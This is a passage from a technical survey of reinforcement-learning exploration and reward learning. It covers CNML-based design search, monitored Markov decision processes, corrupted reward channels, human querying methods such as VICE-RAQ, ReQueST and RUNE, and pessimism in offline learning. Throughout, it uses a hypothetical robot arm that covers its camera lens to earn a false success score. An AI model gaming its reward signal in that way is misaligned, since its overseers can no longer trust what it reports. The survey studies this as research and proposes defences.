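Fu and Levine used CNML to prevent a search from exploiting a learned model. In their setting, an engineer has measured results for a fixed set of designs, such as the temperatures at which different materials become superconducting. The engineer wants a better design but can't run new tests. A program that simply searches for the design a learned model scores highest is likely to find one that the model overrates.

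The NEMO method divides the possible results into 20 or 40 ranges and keeps one network for each range. The search then repeats three steps.

1. Train each network on the data plus the current design, as if the design's result fell in that network's range.
2. Take the probability that each network gives to its own range, and rescale these so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the expected result and change the design slightly to increase it.

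Far from the data, every network can fit its assigned result, so the probabilities spread out and the expected result moves towards the middle of the possible values. Fu and Levine compared CNML with an ensemble of 32 networks on a simple curve with gaps in the data. In the gaps, the ensemble members often agreed on a wrong result, while CNML correctly gave a wide range of possible results.

They then tested NEMO on six design problems, with each method proposing 128 designs. The table shows the best and median scores, averaged over 16 runs, for the four problems that include an ensemble. Higher scores are better.

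| Problem | NEMO, best | Ensemble, best | NEMO, median | Ensemble, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 127.0 | 88.0 | 66.4 | 48.7 |
| Fluorescent protein | 3.36 | 2.92 | 3.22 | 2.91 |
| Active molecule | 6.68 | 6.53 | 5.81 | 6.41 |
| Controller for a one-legged robot | 2,130 | 1,877 | 390 | 363 |

NEMO's largest gain was on the superconductor problem, where the best material in the original data scored 73.9. Its median for molecules was lower than the ensemble's, and the robot results varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain. The ensemble averaged its members' predictions, so these results don't show that CNML is better than a conservative ensemble that takes the lowest prediction. For the materials and molecules, a separately trained model stood in for laboratory tests, so even the final scores could contain errors that a search might exploit.

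MURAL and NEMO can use the same estimator for opposite purposes because CNML pulls uncertain predictions towards the middle from both sides. Suppose an ordinary detector scores State B at 0.95 and State C at 0.02. If the network can fit either label to each state, CNML moves both scores close to 0.5. This makes it pessimistic about B and optimistic about C, even though it has no information about which is the real success.

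Whether a score of 0.5 attracts the agent depends on what else is available. Early in MURAL, nearly every familiar state scores close to 0, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar ones. NEMO searches for the highest possible result, so it passes over options with middling predictions. Similarly, a robot arm that has found nothing better than 0.1 would try covering the lens, but it would have no reason to if it could reliably earn 0.9 at a familiar success.

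### Later methods

Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*, used MURAL's classifier to choose practice goals for an agent. Their method, OUTPACE, looks through the states the agent has already reached and picks goals that are uncertain or likely to be successes. If p is the CNML probability of success, a candidate's basic score is

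1 − |(1 − p) − p| + c · max(p − 0.5, 0).

The first part measures uncertainty and is highest at p = 0.5. The rest favours likely successes, with a weight c that defaults to 4. When c = 4, the whole expression equals 2p for every p, so OUTPACE ranks practice goals by the same probability that MURAL uses as a reward.

Cho and colleagues found that this probability was not enough, because numerical errors sometimes made familiar states near the start or at the edges of explored areas look uncertain. They added a term that favours states many steps from the start, and replaced MURAL's reward with one based on estimated travel time. When they chose goals by the CNML score alone, the agent struggled to progress towards the final goal. The full method outperformed earlier ways of choosing practice goals in mazes and robot tasks, but the time needed to score states remained a limitation.

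More recent work gets both exploration and guidance from a single goal state, without a success classifier. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) trains an agent that always tries to reach the same goal. Its networks learn to give each action a representation similar to those of the states that tend to follow it, and the agent chooses actions whose representations are similar to the goal's.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this leads to exploration. At the start of training, all states have nearly the same representation, so every state looks like the goal. When the agent visits a region and doesn't find the goal, training makes that region look less like it, and the agent moves on. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the successful path look more like it, and the agent follows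 that path again. The paper proves the decline in similarity for a simplified case and shows the later increase in experiments with mazes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each averaged over eight runs. A version without neural networks behaved the same way.

A successful visit therefore strengthens the route to the goal, whereas in MURAL it adds another failure label. But this works because the task is to reach one known state. If the goal is a photograph of the door at 45 degrees, the method cannot recognise that State C is also a success. Exploration may also be incomplete if the goal is unreachable. In one test in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, an agent with an impossible goal got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored.

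MURAL's count formula reappears in SASR, a method that Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, designed for tasks where the true reward is rare. SASR counts how often a state appears in successful attempts, S, and in failed ones, F. It adds to the true reward a random draw from a probability distribution with mean

(S + 1) / (S + F + 2).

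For an unseen state, the draw is uniform between 0 and 1, which makes the agent's behaviour more varied. As the counts grow, the draws settle close to the state's actual success rate. Ma and colleagues report that this made learning faster and more stable on tasks with very rare rewards.

SASR uses the same formula as MURAL but different labels. Suppose an agent has passed through a state 98 times and succeeded in 88 of those attempts. SASR gives the state an average score of 0.89. In MURAL's tabular case, a state visited 98 times that is not among the success examples gets a score of 0.01, however many of the attempts succeeded. SASR can use the successes because the environment reports the outcome of each attempt.

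## What changes if the agent can check whether it succeeded?

Unlike the agent in SASR, a robot arm with a success detector doesn't find out whether it really opened a door unless someone looks or fits a sensor to the door. Checking takes time or money, so the agent has to decide when a check is worthwhile. Optimism handles this decision badly because it sends the agent to uncertain states on the assumption that visiting them will correct its estimates, which happens only if the visit reveals the true outcome.

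### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies this problem using monitored Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, dynamics and rewards described at the start. The monitored version adds a monitor, a second process that determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor could be a sensor that the agent switches on, or a person who comes and goes. It has its own states and actions, and often its own penalty.

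At each step the agent sees either the true reward or a blank, written ⊥. Hidden rewards still count towards the return. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that the task stays the same when a human supervisor leaves, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. An arm that opens the door in an empty room still earns the reward, but it can't learn from that success because it doesn't see the reward.

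A corridor with two coins shows why optimism fails here. A small coin lies at the left end and a large one at the right end, and the agent starts one cell from the small coin. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, and pressing it reduces the agent's reward. Once the agent knows the values, its best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button.

Suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, the large coin is eight moves away, pressing the button reduces the reward by 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.99. An optimistic agent might start by valuing both coins at 2.

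| Plan | Optimistic value | True value | Does the agent see the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the small coin | 2.00 | 0.10 | No |
| Take the large coin | 1.86 | 0.93 | No |
| Press the button, then take the large coin | 1.66 or less | 0.73 or less | Yes |

The agent takes the small coin but doesn't see the reward, so it still values the coin at 2 and makes the same choice on every later attempt. If the reward had been visible, one visit would have lowered the estimate to 0.1, and the agent would have gone to the right.

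More frequent rewards elsewhere don't help. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties soonest. The agent could replace each hidden reward with a learned estimate, but the estimate improves only when the agent sees rewards.

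Hidden rewards also complicate count-based bonuses. A bonus that counts visits fades even where the agent has never seen a reward. Counting observed rewards instead avoids this, but the bonus then never fades where the reward is always hidden, so the agent keeps going back.

### Exploration that ignores the reward

Parisi and colleagues propose an agent whose exploration doesn't depend on its reward estimates at all. At every step t it does the following.

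1. It finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often. Call the number of tries N.
2. It calculates log(t)/N.
3. If the result is above a fixed threshold, it heads for that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return.

With a threshold of 1, the agent aims to have tried each combination about 7 times by step 1,000 and about 14 times by step 1,000,000. Exploration never stops, but it takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. To learn how to reach the combination it has chosen, the agent trains a separate set of values on a signal that is 1 when it gets there and 0 otherwise. It can always see this signal, whatever the monitor hides. In the corridor, the agent eventually presses the button simply because it has seldom done so.

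The researchers tested this method in small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid each non-zero reward half the time at random. The others penalized the agent 0.2 for asking for a reward, keeping a monitor switched on, consulting one of several experts who were not always available, or working through a sequence of actions that unlocked the rewards. Only this method succeeded in every setting, finding the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs in each. Pure optimism was ideal when the world was deterministic and every reward was visible, but it settled on poor policies when half of the non-zero rewards were hidden at random.

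The method's guarantee requires that the agent can see each reward in at least some circumstances. If a reward is always hidden, the agent keeps its initial estimate of that reward.

### Adding pessimism, and then a reason to look

Kazemipour and colleagues address rewards that nobody will ever reveal. They seek the policy that performs best if every such reward takes its lowest possible value. If nobody could ever inspect the open door in State C of the earlier three-state example, this policy would always avoid it.

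Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, extends an older method that builds a model of the world, adds a bonus of β/√N to each estimated reward, and plans the best actions under the resulting model. They developed it in three steps, each solving a problem the previous one left.

**Bonuses for everything uncertain.** The agent has to learn the environment's rewards, the monitor's costs and the dynamics, so each gets its own bonus:

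R_basic = r_env + r_mon + β₁/√N_env + β₂/√N_mon + β₃/√N_all.

Here r_env and r_mon are the average rewards seen so far from the environment and the monitor. N_mon counts how often the agent has tried the monitor action in the monitor's current state, and N_all counts the full combination of environment and monitor. N_env counts only the tries of the environment action where the agent saw the reward. If the reward is always hidden, N_env never grows, so the agent keeps looking forever.

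**The worst case for rewards never seen.** If N_env is zero, the algorithm drops the environment's estimate and bonus and substitutes r_min, the lowest possible reward:

R_opt = r_min + r_mon + β₂/√N_mon + β₃/√N_all.

Otherwise R_opt equals R_basic. This stops the endless search, but it also discourages the agent from visiting places where it could see the reward with a little more effort, even though one observation would end the pessimism.

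**Episodes for looking.** The algorithm therefore sets some episodes aside for observing rewards. In these, it ignores the task and plans with

R_obs = [1 − exp(−c/N_all)] + β₄/√N_all,

where the term in square brackets applies only if the agent has never seen that reward. It is an upper estimate of the chance that the next try will reveal the reward, given that N_all tries have not. With c = 3, it is 0.95 after one try, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent looks hard at first and gradually accepts that there is nothing to see.

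In the theoretical version, all the observing episodes come at the start. In practice, the researchers let the number of observing episodes grow with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, and they tuned the base of the logarithm by hand for each task. With the natural logarithm, the agent would have spent about 7 of its first 1,000 episodes observing.

### How much harder does a rare observation make learning?

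Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy comes within ε of the best worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of the longest episode and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.05, the bound grows twentyfold, which makes sense because the agent then needs 20 tries on average to see such a reward once. The researchers also show, in a simpler setting of one-step choices, that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

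The bound describes how difficulty grows, but it isn't a useful estimate of training time. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁵ alone is ten billion. Rewards with no chance of appearing don't enter ρ, because the worst-case policy doesn't require information about them.

The Bottleneck task tests all three steps. The agent moves through a grid to a treasure with a reward of 1, past gold bars with a reward of 0.1 and a snake with a penalty of 10. Some cells also carry a penalty of 10, but it is always hidden from the agent. A button switches the monitor on and off. While it is on, the agent sees the other rewards but loses 0.2 per step, so five monitored steps cancel out the treasure's reward. In a harder version, the monitor reveals a reward only 5% of the time, so the agent needs about 20 monitored steps on average to see one reward, and loses about 4 in total.

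Monitored MBIE-EB found the policy with the best worst-case result in both versions, though much more slowly in the harder one. When the researchers gave it a description of how the monitor worked in advance, it needed about 30% fewer steps. Directed exploration, the method from 2024, kept visiting the hidden cells because it never revised its random initial estimates of them. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than directed exploration in 43 of 48 benchmark settings and about equally well in the other five.

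Bottleneck favors a pessimistic algorithm because the hidden cells really are as bad as the algorithm assumes. It would have avoided those cells even if one of them had held the treasure. The older method fails partly because of its initial estimates, and Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually find the right policy if those estimates were pessimistic. Both algorithms rely on counting visits to individual states, so neither yet works with camera images.

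### When the observation itself can be wrong

In these studies, the monitor reports either the true reward or nothing. Kazemipour and colleagues explicitly assume this, because if a monitor could report any number, its reports might have nothing to do with the task. A success detector violates the assumption because it always returns a number, which may be high even when the gripper covers the camera lens.

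Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analyse this harder case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward, which a corruption function unknown to the agent turns into the observed reward. They measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start.

They first show that if there are no limits on how the signal can be corrupted, no agent can do well in the worst case. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose an open door is worth 1 and a covered lens 0 in one world, and the values are reversed in the other. The detector's errors also differ, so that it gives identical scores in both. A policy that opens the door on 80% of steps and covers the lens on the rest earns 0.8 per step in the ordinary world and 0.2 in the mirrored one. Any policy's earnings in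 the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so in one of them it misses out on at least half of the maximum possible reward.

The detector's scores can't rule out the mirrored world. That takes outside knowledge, such as the fact that nobody wants a robot to cover its own camera. The success examples are one source of such knowledge, so a real arm is in a better position than the theorem suggests, at least in states that resemble the examples.

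Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there, that many states have high true rewards, and that at most two states are corrupt. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still miss almost all the true reward available, and so can a more careful agent that treats each observed reward as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. With n states that might be corrupt, the average regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred.

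The careful agent fails because, after visiting every state, it settles on a favourite. There is always another possible world that would have produced the same observations, but where the favourite is the worst state and one that looked terrible is the best. The agent would behave the same way in that world. This is a worst case, and an agent with good prior beliefs may rarely encounter such a world, but the agent can't learn from further practice which world it is in.

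### Checking from somewhere else

According to Everitt and colleagues, the problem arises because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If covering the lens produces a high score, the agent's only evidence about that state's reward comes while the lens is covered, so nothing ever contradicts the score.

Suppose instead that the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. In one state it has a clear view of a shut door, which scores 0. In the other its lens is covered, which scores 1. At most one of the two viewpoints is unreliable. If each viewpoint gives a score only for its own state, then either the scores are right, both states are failures, or both are successes. If each viewpoint gives scores for both states and the two viewpoints agree, the scores they agree on must be right, because otherwise both viewpoints would be wrong.

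When reports about a state's reward may disagree and at most q viewpoints are unreliable, the agent can learn the true reward by majority vote from more than 2q viewpoints, or from one viewpoint known to be safe. If one camera is unreliable, for example, the agent needs three cameras in total, or one that nothing can block. Everitt and colleagues prove that under these conditions an agent can learn every true reward in a finite time, and that its average regret then falls to zero. Their proof uses an agent that explores at random, so the bound on the learning time is very large. With 100 states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the bound is about 21 trillion steps.

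The result suggests that, in the door example, the arm could finish each attempt by drawing back to a fixed position with a clear view of the cabinet, and the detector could score only the image taken there. Covering the lens during the attempt would then not raise the score. An ensemble of detectors doesn't offer the same protection, because all its networks would receive the same dark image.

This argument works for sensor errors, which depend on where the agent is. It fails if the person or model judging the state is mistaken about what counts as success, because the same error would appear from every viewpoint. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about human evaluations, which they list among the ways to get evidence from outside the current state.

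### Asking a person about real attempts

Singh and colleagues, whose door-opening task appeared at the start, let the robot ask a person whether it succeeded. Their method, VICE-RAQ, runs the VICE loop but pauses at regular intervals to pick the image with the highest predicted chance of success among those recorded since the last question. A person then says whether that image shows a success.

Singh and colleagues found that asking instead about the image the classifier is least sure of did not work very well. They argue that the classifier only has to be accurate where its errors attract the policy, and a false success has a high score by definition. Also, most states are failures, so asking about a high-scoring image is more likely to uncover a rare success.

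If the person answers yes, the image joins the success examples. If the person answers no, nothing changes, because the VICE loop has already labelled the image a failure. The combined method therefore uses the person's answers mainly to protect real successes and the automatic labels to suppress false ones. State C needs this correction, since one confirmed image of the door lying flat against the next cabinet would teach the classifier a form of success that the original photographs left out. The loop still draws its failures from all past experience, including the confirmed image, so the answer adds evidence against the wrong label without removing it.

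The researchers trained a real robot arm on three tasks, starting with 80 success examples per task. The table gives success rates over ten trials. "Questions only" leaves out the automatic failure labels, and "VICE only" leaves out the questions.

| | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth over a box | Putting a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
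| Training time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Questions | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fewer than one in 200 training steps led to a question, but the answers turned failure into complete success at pushing. The book task had several free slots, so success could look different from one attempt to the next. Each task had only ten trials, but the differences in results were large.

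In simulation, VICE-RAQ opened the door nearly 100% of the time in all five runs, while VICE alone and questions alone succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Agents that received the true outcome as a reward at every step did worse, failing in all but one run. An arm that never opens the door receives only failure signals, so it can't learn from them which movements bring it closer. VICE-RAQ combines occasional true answers about success with a learned reward that increases as the arm makes progress.

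Asking a person about the highest-scoring image can confirm a success that the classifier partly recognises, but it seldom uncovers one that the classifier has missed entirely. If the classifier gives an open door a low score, as it might in evening light, the person will probably never see the image.

It also matters what the person can see. Someone who judges only the robot's image can't tell what a covered lens is hiding and will presumably answer no, which is safe if the door is shut but misses a success if it is open. Someone standing next to the cabinet could see whether the door is open, and would provide the independent viewpoint the theory requires.

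### Asking about imagined behaviour

The robot in VICE-RAQ has to reach a state before it can ask about it. ReQueST, the method introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), removes that requirement. It first learns from random movements how the world behaves. It then generates imagined behaviour, asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains an ensemble of reward models on the labels. An agent acts on the learned reward only after this training.

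For each question, a search looks for the sequence of states and actions τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the probability of the sequence according to the learned model of the world, and λ sets how realistic it must be. J measures how useful the question would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it in turn:

- **High reward.** J is the total predicted reward. This finds behaviour that the reward model may wrongly approve of.
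- **Low reward.** J is minus the total predicted reward. This supplies examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary practice might never produce.
- **Uncertainty.** J is the average disagreement between each member of the ensemble and the ensemble as a whole.
- **Novelty.** J increases with the distance from everything the person has already labelled.

A deliberately skewed navigation task shows the benefit. During training, the agent starts in the bottom left corner of a square, near the goal. In the test, it starts in the top right, with a trap in its way. The few demonstrations lead up and to the right towards the goal, so the early reward model predicts that going further in that direction is even better. A policy that followed this prediction would run past the goal. The high-reward questions show the person these places past the goal, and the person labels them neutral, which corrects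 the mistake before any agent acts on it.

Reddy and colleagues measured the model's false-positive rate, the share of neutral and unsafe states it classified as successes. ReQueST made these errors rare and did far better than two methods that collected feedback only on behaviour carried out in the training environment. Its model also classified 100% of the unsafe states as unsafe. The other two methods rarely went near the trap, so their models identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of test attempts.

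Reddy and colleagues then removed each kind of question in turn. In the navigation task, only removing the uncertainty questions made the model less accurate. This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, who got poor results from asking about uncertain states, but the two teams measured different things. Reddy and colleagues tested accuracy over the whole square, where uncertainty is a good guide to what the model doesn't know. Singh and colleagues measured the success of a policy that optimizes for high scores. When Reddy and colleagues measured the agent's true reward in a car-racing game, the low-reward questions mattered most because they supplied examples of driving off the road.

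The advantage of asking about imagined states depends on the agent being used under different conditions from those it was trained in. On both test tasks with such a difference, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes worse, when scored under training conditions. Simulated users who always knew the true reward answered all the questions. A real person may struggle to judge an imagined image, and in the racing game the images made sense only when the search was strictly limited to what was possible under the learned model. The method also can't ask about a state its world model can't produce, so if the arm has never pushed the door all the way round, the method might never ask about State C.

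### Disagreement as a bonus while labels keep arriving

If a person keeps supplying labels, an exploration bonus on the learned reward becomes easier to defend. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use one in their method, RUNE. A teacher compares two short clips of the robot's behaviour and chooses the better one. Three reward models learn from these choices on the assumption that the teacher prefers clip 1 with probability

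exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁)),

where R₀ and R₁ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 1 and 2, the probability is about 0.73. The robot then receives

reward = mean of the three models + β · their standard deviation.

This is the optimistic version of the simple rule from earlier, with β shrinking by a constant percentage at every training step. Where the models disagree, the teacher has probably given little relevant feedback. The bonus leads the robot to those states, new clips from them can be used in questions to the teacher, and the answers bring the models into agreement. If such a state turns out to be worthless, the mean falls along with the bonus, and the robot goes elsewhere.

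Liang and colleagues added the bonus to PEBBLE, an existing method that learns from comparisons, and compared the two versions on simulated robot-arm tasks. A program with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons. The table shows average success rates over five runs, first with a full set of comparisons and then with half as many.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
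| Opening a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 100% |
| | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlocking a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
| | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Opening a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |

In all four tasks, RUNE with half the comparisons did at least as well as PEBBLE with the full set, but the differences are uncertain. PEBBLE's 80% on the sweeping task with the full set has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so a single run may account for the whole gap. The learning curves are better evidence, since RUNE also learned faster than three exploration bonuses based only on unfamiliar states or dynamics rather than on the reward models.

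RUNE's bonus would be riskier in the VICE loop, where the automatic failure labels can make the disagreement vanish without anyone having looked.

### What labels cost, and what happens when they run out

A check is worth making if the agent will use the answer often enough. In the three-state example, learning the true outcome raised the average success rate from 30% to 65%. If a check must add ten successes to be worthwhile, the agent needs to use the answer for about 29 attempts. A robot arm should therefore check early if it will open the same door all year, but not if it will open it only twice.

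The number of labels varies widely between methods. At five seconds each, the 75 questions in the book task would take a person about six minutes, and 10,000 comparisons would take about 14 hours. The tasks and the kinds of question differ, so this doesn't show that yes-or-no questions are a hundred times as efficient as comparisons. VICE-RAQ also requires more of a person than the answering time suggests. A robot that drapes a cloth for four hours and asks 50 questions interrupts somebody about every five minutes, and that person has already supplied 80 photographs. Singh and colleagues consider even 50 questions a real burden and suggest that better estimates of the classifier's uncertainty could reduce the number.

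The effect of ending supervision depends on how a method treats missing labels. Monitored MBIE-EB keeps the rewards it has observed and assumes the worst about the rest, so losing the supervisor leaves it cautious but no less accurate. Deciding when to stop looking for unobserved rewards is still difficult, and Kazemipour and colleagues leave a better rule to future work. ReQueST collects its feedback before the agent starts to act. The person can inspect the imagined behaviour and continue giving feedback until the reward model seems right, but an error that appears only in use remains uncorrected.

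In RUNE, the weight β on the disagreement bonus shrinks with training steps, whether or not labels arrive. If the teacher stops labeling while β is still large, the robot keeps earning a bonus for disagreements that nobody will resolve. If β has already shrunk, the robot follows the average of the three models, including any mistake they all share.

VICE-RAQ's loop continues to label every visited state a failure after the questions end. Successes that resemble the confirmed examples have some protection, but if the arm later discovers a new kind of success, training will gradually steer the arm away from it. Singh and colleagues spread their questions evenly over each run, so their experiments don't show how quickly this would happen. A developer with a fixed number of questions could save some for high-scoring images that look unlike anything the person has confirmed. The alternative is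 to stop retraining the classifier when the questions end, which preserves what it has learned but lets the policy exploit its remaining errors.

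## What does pessimism cost when learning from recorded data?

An agent that learns offline, from recorded attempts alone, can't correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying that action. Pessimism protects against such overestimates but has two drawbacks. The agent avoids good actions that rarely appear in the recordings, and if it later resumes practice, it may improve slowly or even get worse at first.

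### Why recordings favour pessimism

Suppose the recordings show a robot arm pulling a door handle in two ways. A straight pull earned an average reward of 0.6 over 1,000 attempts, and a twisting pull earned an average of 0.9 over four attempts. Let the bonus or penalty be 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts.

| Action | Attempts | Average reward | 1/√n | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
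|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pull | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Twisting pull | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

The pessimistic agent rejects the action with the higher estimated value. A robot arm that could still practise might try the twist a few more times and keep whichever pull worked better, but an offline agent has to choose using only the recorded data. If the twist's true value is 0.9, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per attempt for as long as the policy is in use.

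Whether dropping the twist is right depends on how many other rarely tried actions the recordings contain. Suppose the reward of a single attempt has a standard deviation of 1, so the average over n attempts has a standard error of 1/√n. If the twist is the only alternative and the agent had no prior information about it, the twist has about a 73% chance of beating the straight pull, so dropping it is probably a mistake.

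Now suppose there are ten alternatives, each tried four times and each truly worth 0. The best-looking one will have an average of about 0.77 by luck alone. An agent that picks the highest average will choose a worthless action about 71% of the time. The penalty reduces this to about 15%.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation. Each estimate may be right on average, but the agent uses the same data to estimate values and to choose an action, so it tends to choose one whose estimate is too high. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, extends the penalty to tasks with many steps. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it adds the estimated reward to the estimated value of the next state, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty is an ordinary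 exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

To see what the penalty guarantees for a single decision, suppose each action's estimated value is within b of its true value, where b is larger for rarely tried actions, and the agent subtracts b from each estimate.

1. The chosen action's true value is at least as high as its pessimistic score.
2. That score is at least as high as the best action's pessimistic score, because the agent picks the highest.
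3. The best action's pessimistic score is at most 2b below its true value, with one b for the possible error and one for the penalty.

The agent therefore loses at most twice the best action's b, regardless of errors in its estimates of the other actions. If b is 1/√n, the loss is at most 0.06 when the straight pull is best, but could be as large as 1 when the twist is best.

By the same argument, an optimistic agent loses at most twice the b of the action it chooses. During practice, that b shrinks each time the agent tries the action. It never shrinks when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, so if the agent chooses the twist, the twist's b stays at 0.5.

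Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for longer tasks, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's route. If the recordings cover that route well, this limit falls as the inverse square root of the number of recorded attempts, so halving it takes four times as many. The guarantee is weak if the recordings miss that route. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high.

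### Is pessimism the best rule?

Jin and colleagues conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal in the class of problems they study, apart from factors that depend on the size and length of the task. Minimax optimal means that no other method has a better worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that this is a weaker recommendation than it sounds. They study a single choice among k actions and score each one by

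average reward + α/√n.

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, neutral when α is zero, and optimistic when α is positive. Over a wide range of α on both sides of zero, the worst-case loss is at most a constant times 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of times the least-tried action was tried. No rule can improve on the 1/√n rate in the worst case, so by this standard optimism and neutrality are as good as pessimism.

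This is because the worst case depends on the action with the least data. Four recorded twisting pulls are too few to tell whether the twist is better or worse than the straight pull, so any rule will be wrong in one of those cases.

Pessimism and optimism do well on different problems. Pessimism does well when the recordings include many attempts at some good action, and optimism when they include many attempts at all the bad actions, because whatever remains must be better. For example, if a robot arm had spent a year failing to open a door in the same few ways, a pessimistic agent would repeat the least bad of them, while an optimistic one would try something else.

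Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 actions. With two actions, each rule was best on half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, pessimism was best on nearly all of them, because optimism works well only when every bad action has plenty of data. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one attempt each, the guarantee for pessimism is better than the one for optimism with a probability of at least 99.6%. Real recordings don't cover actions at random, though. A skilled operator's recordings favour pessimism even more, and a beginner's may favour optimism.

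Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best possible result on every problem. They can justify pessimism only with a different standard, which compares the loss with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. Pessimism is nearly optimal by that standard, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. But the standard allows larger losses where the best action is hard to evaluate. An agent could therefore meet it while avoiding State C, the unfamiliar but real success in which the door lies flat against the next cabinet.

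### Pessimism about values

An offline agent can be pessimistic about the return of an action, about what the action will do, or about the reward. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers estimated returns. Its training objective, as Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Cal-QL*, is to minimize

α · (average Q for the policy's actions − average Q for the recorded actions) + ½ · average squared error.

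Here Q is the estimated return and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The squared error compares each estimate with a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The term in brackets lowers the estimates for actions the policy prefers and raises them for actions in the recordings.

The effect is easy to calculate for one state in which each action has its own estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives

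Q = target − α · (policy's share / recorded share − 1),

where the shares are how often the policy and the recordings take the action. Suppose α is 0.01 and the policy chooses the twist half the time, but only 1% of the recorded pulls are twists. The ratio is 50, so the penalty is 0.49. If the other 99% are straight pulls, their estimate rises by about 0.005.

CQL therefore needs no measure of uncertainty, but it also doesn't correct errors in the recorded rewards. Pessimism about values guards against unfamiliar actions, but not against a familiar action that is wrongly scored as a success. Suppose the gripper covers the camera lens in 20% of the recordings and the success detector scores that view at 0.95. Covering the lens then has a high reward, and CQL barely penalizes it because it appears so often in the data.

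### Pessimism about dynamics

Another approach is to learn a model that predicts the next state and let the agent practise inside it. The agent can then make as many simulated attempts as it needs, but its policy may learn to rely on the model's errors. For example, the model might wrongly predict that the gripper can pass through the door. Designers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the prediction is uncertain.

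Lu, Ball and colleagues tested whether such penalties are high where the predictions are wrong, in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The penalty in a method called MOPO is the largest amount of noise that any model in an ensemble predicts. In another method, MOReL, it is the largest difference between any two models' predictions. They compared these penalties with the standard deviation across the ensemble and with a more complicated measure, which compares one model's prediction with those of the rest.

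They ran two tests on simulated robots. In the first, they trained the models on one set of recordings and measured their errors on recordings of other policies. In the second, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty, selected five whose predicted returns were far above their true returns, and replayed those policies' actions in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no correlation.

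| Penalty | Running robot, other recordings | Hopping robot, other recordings | Running robot, misled policies | Hopping robot, misled policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
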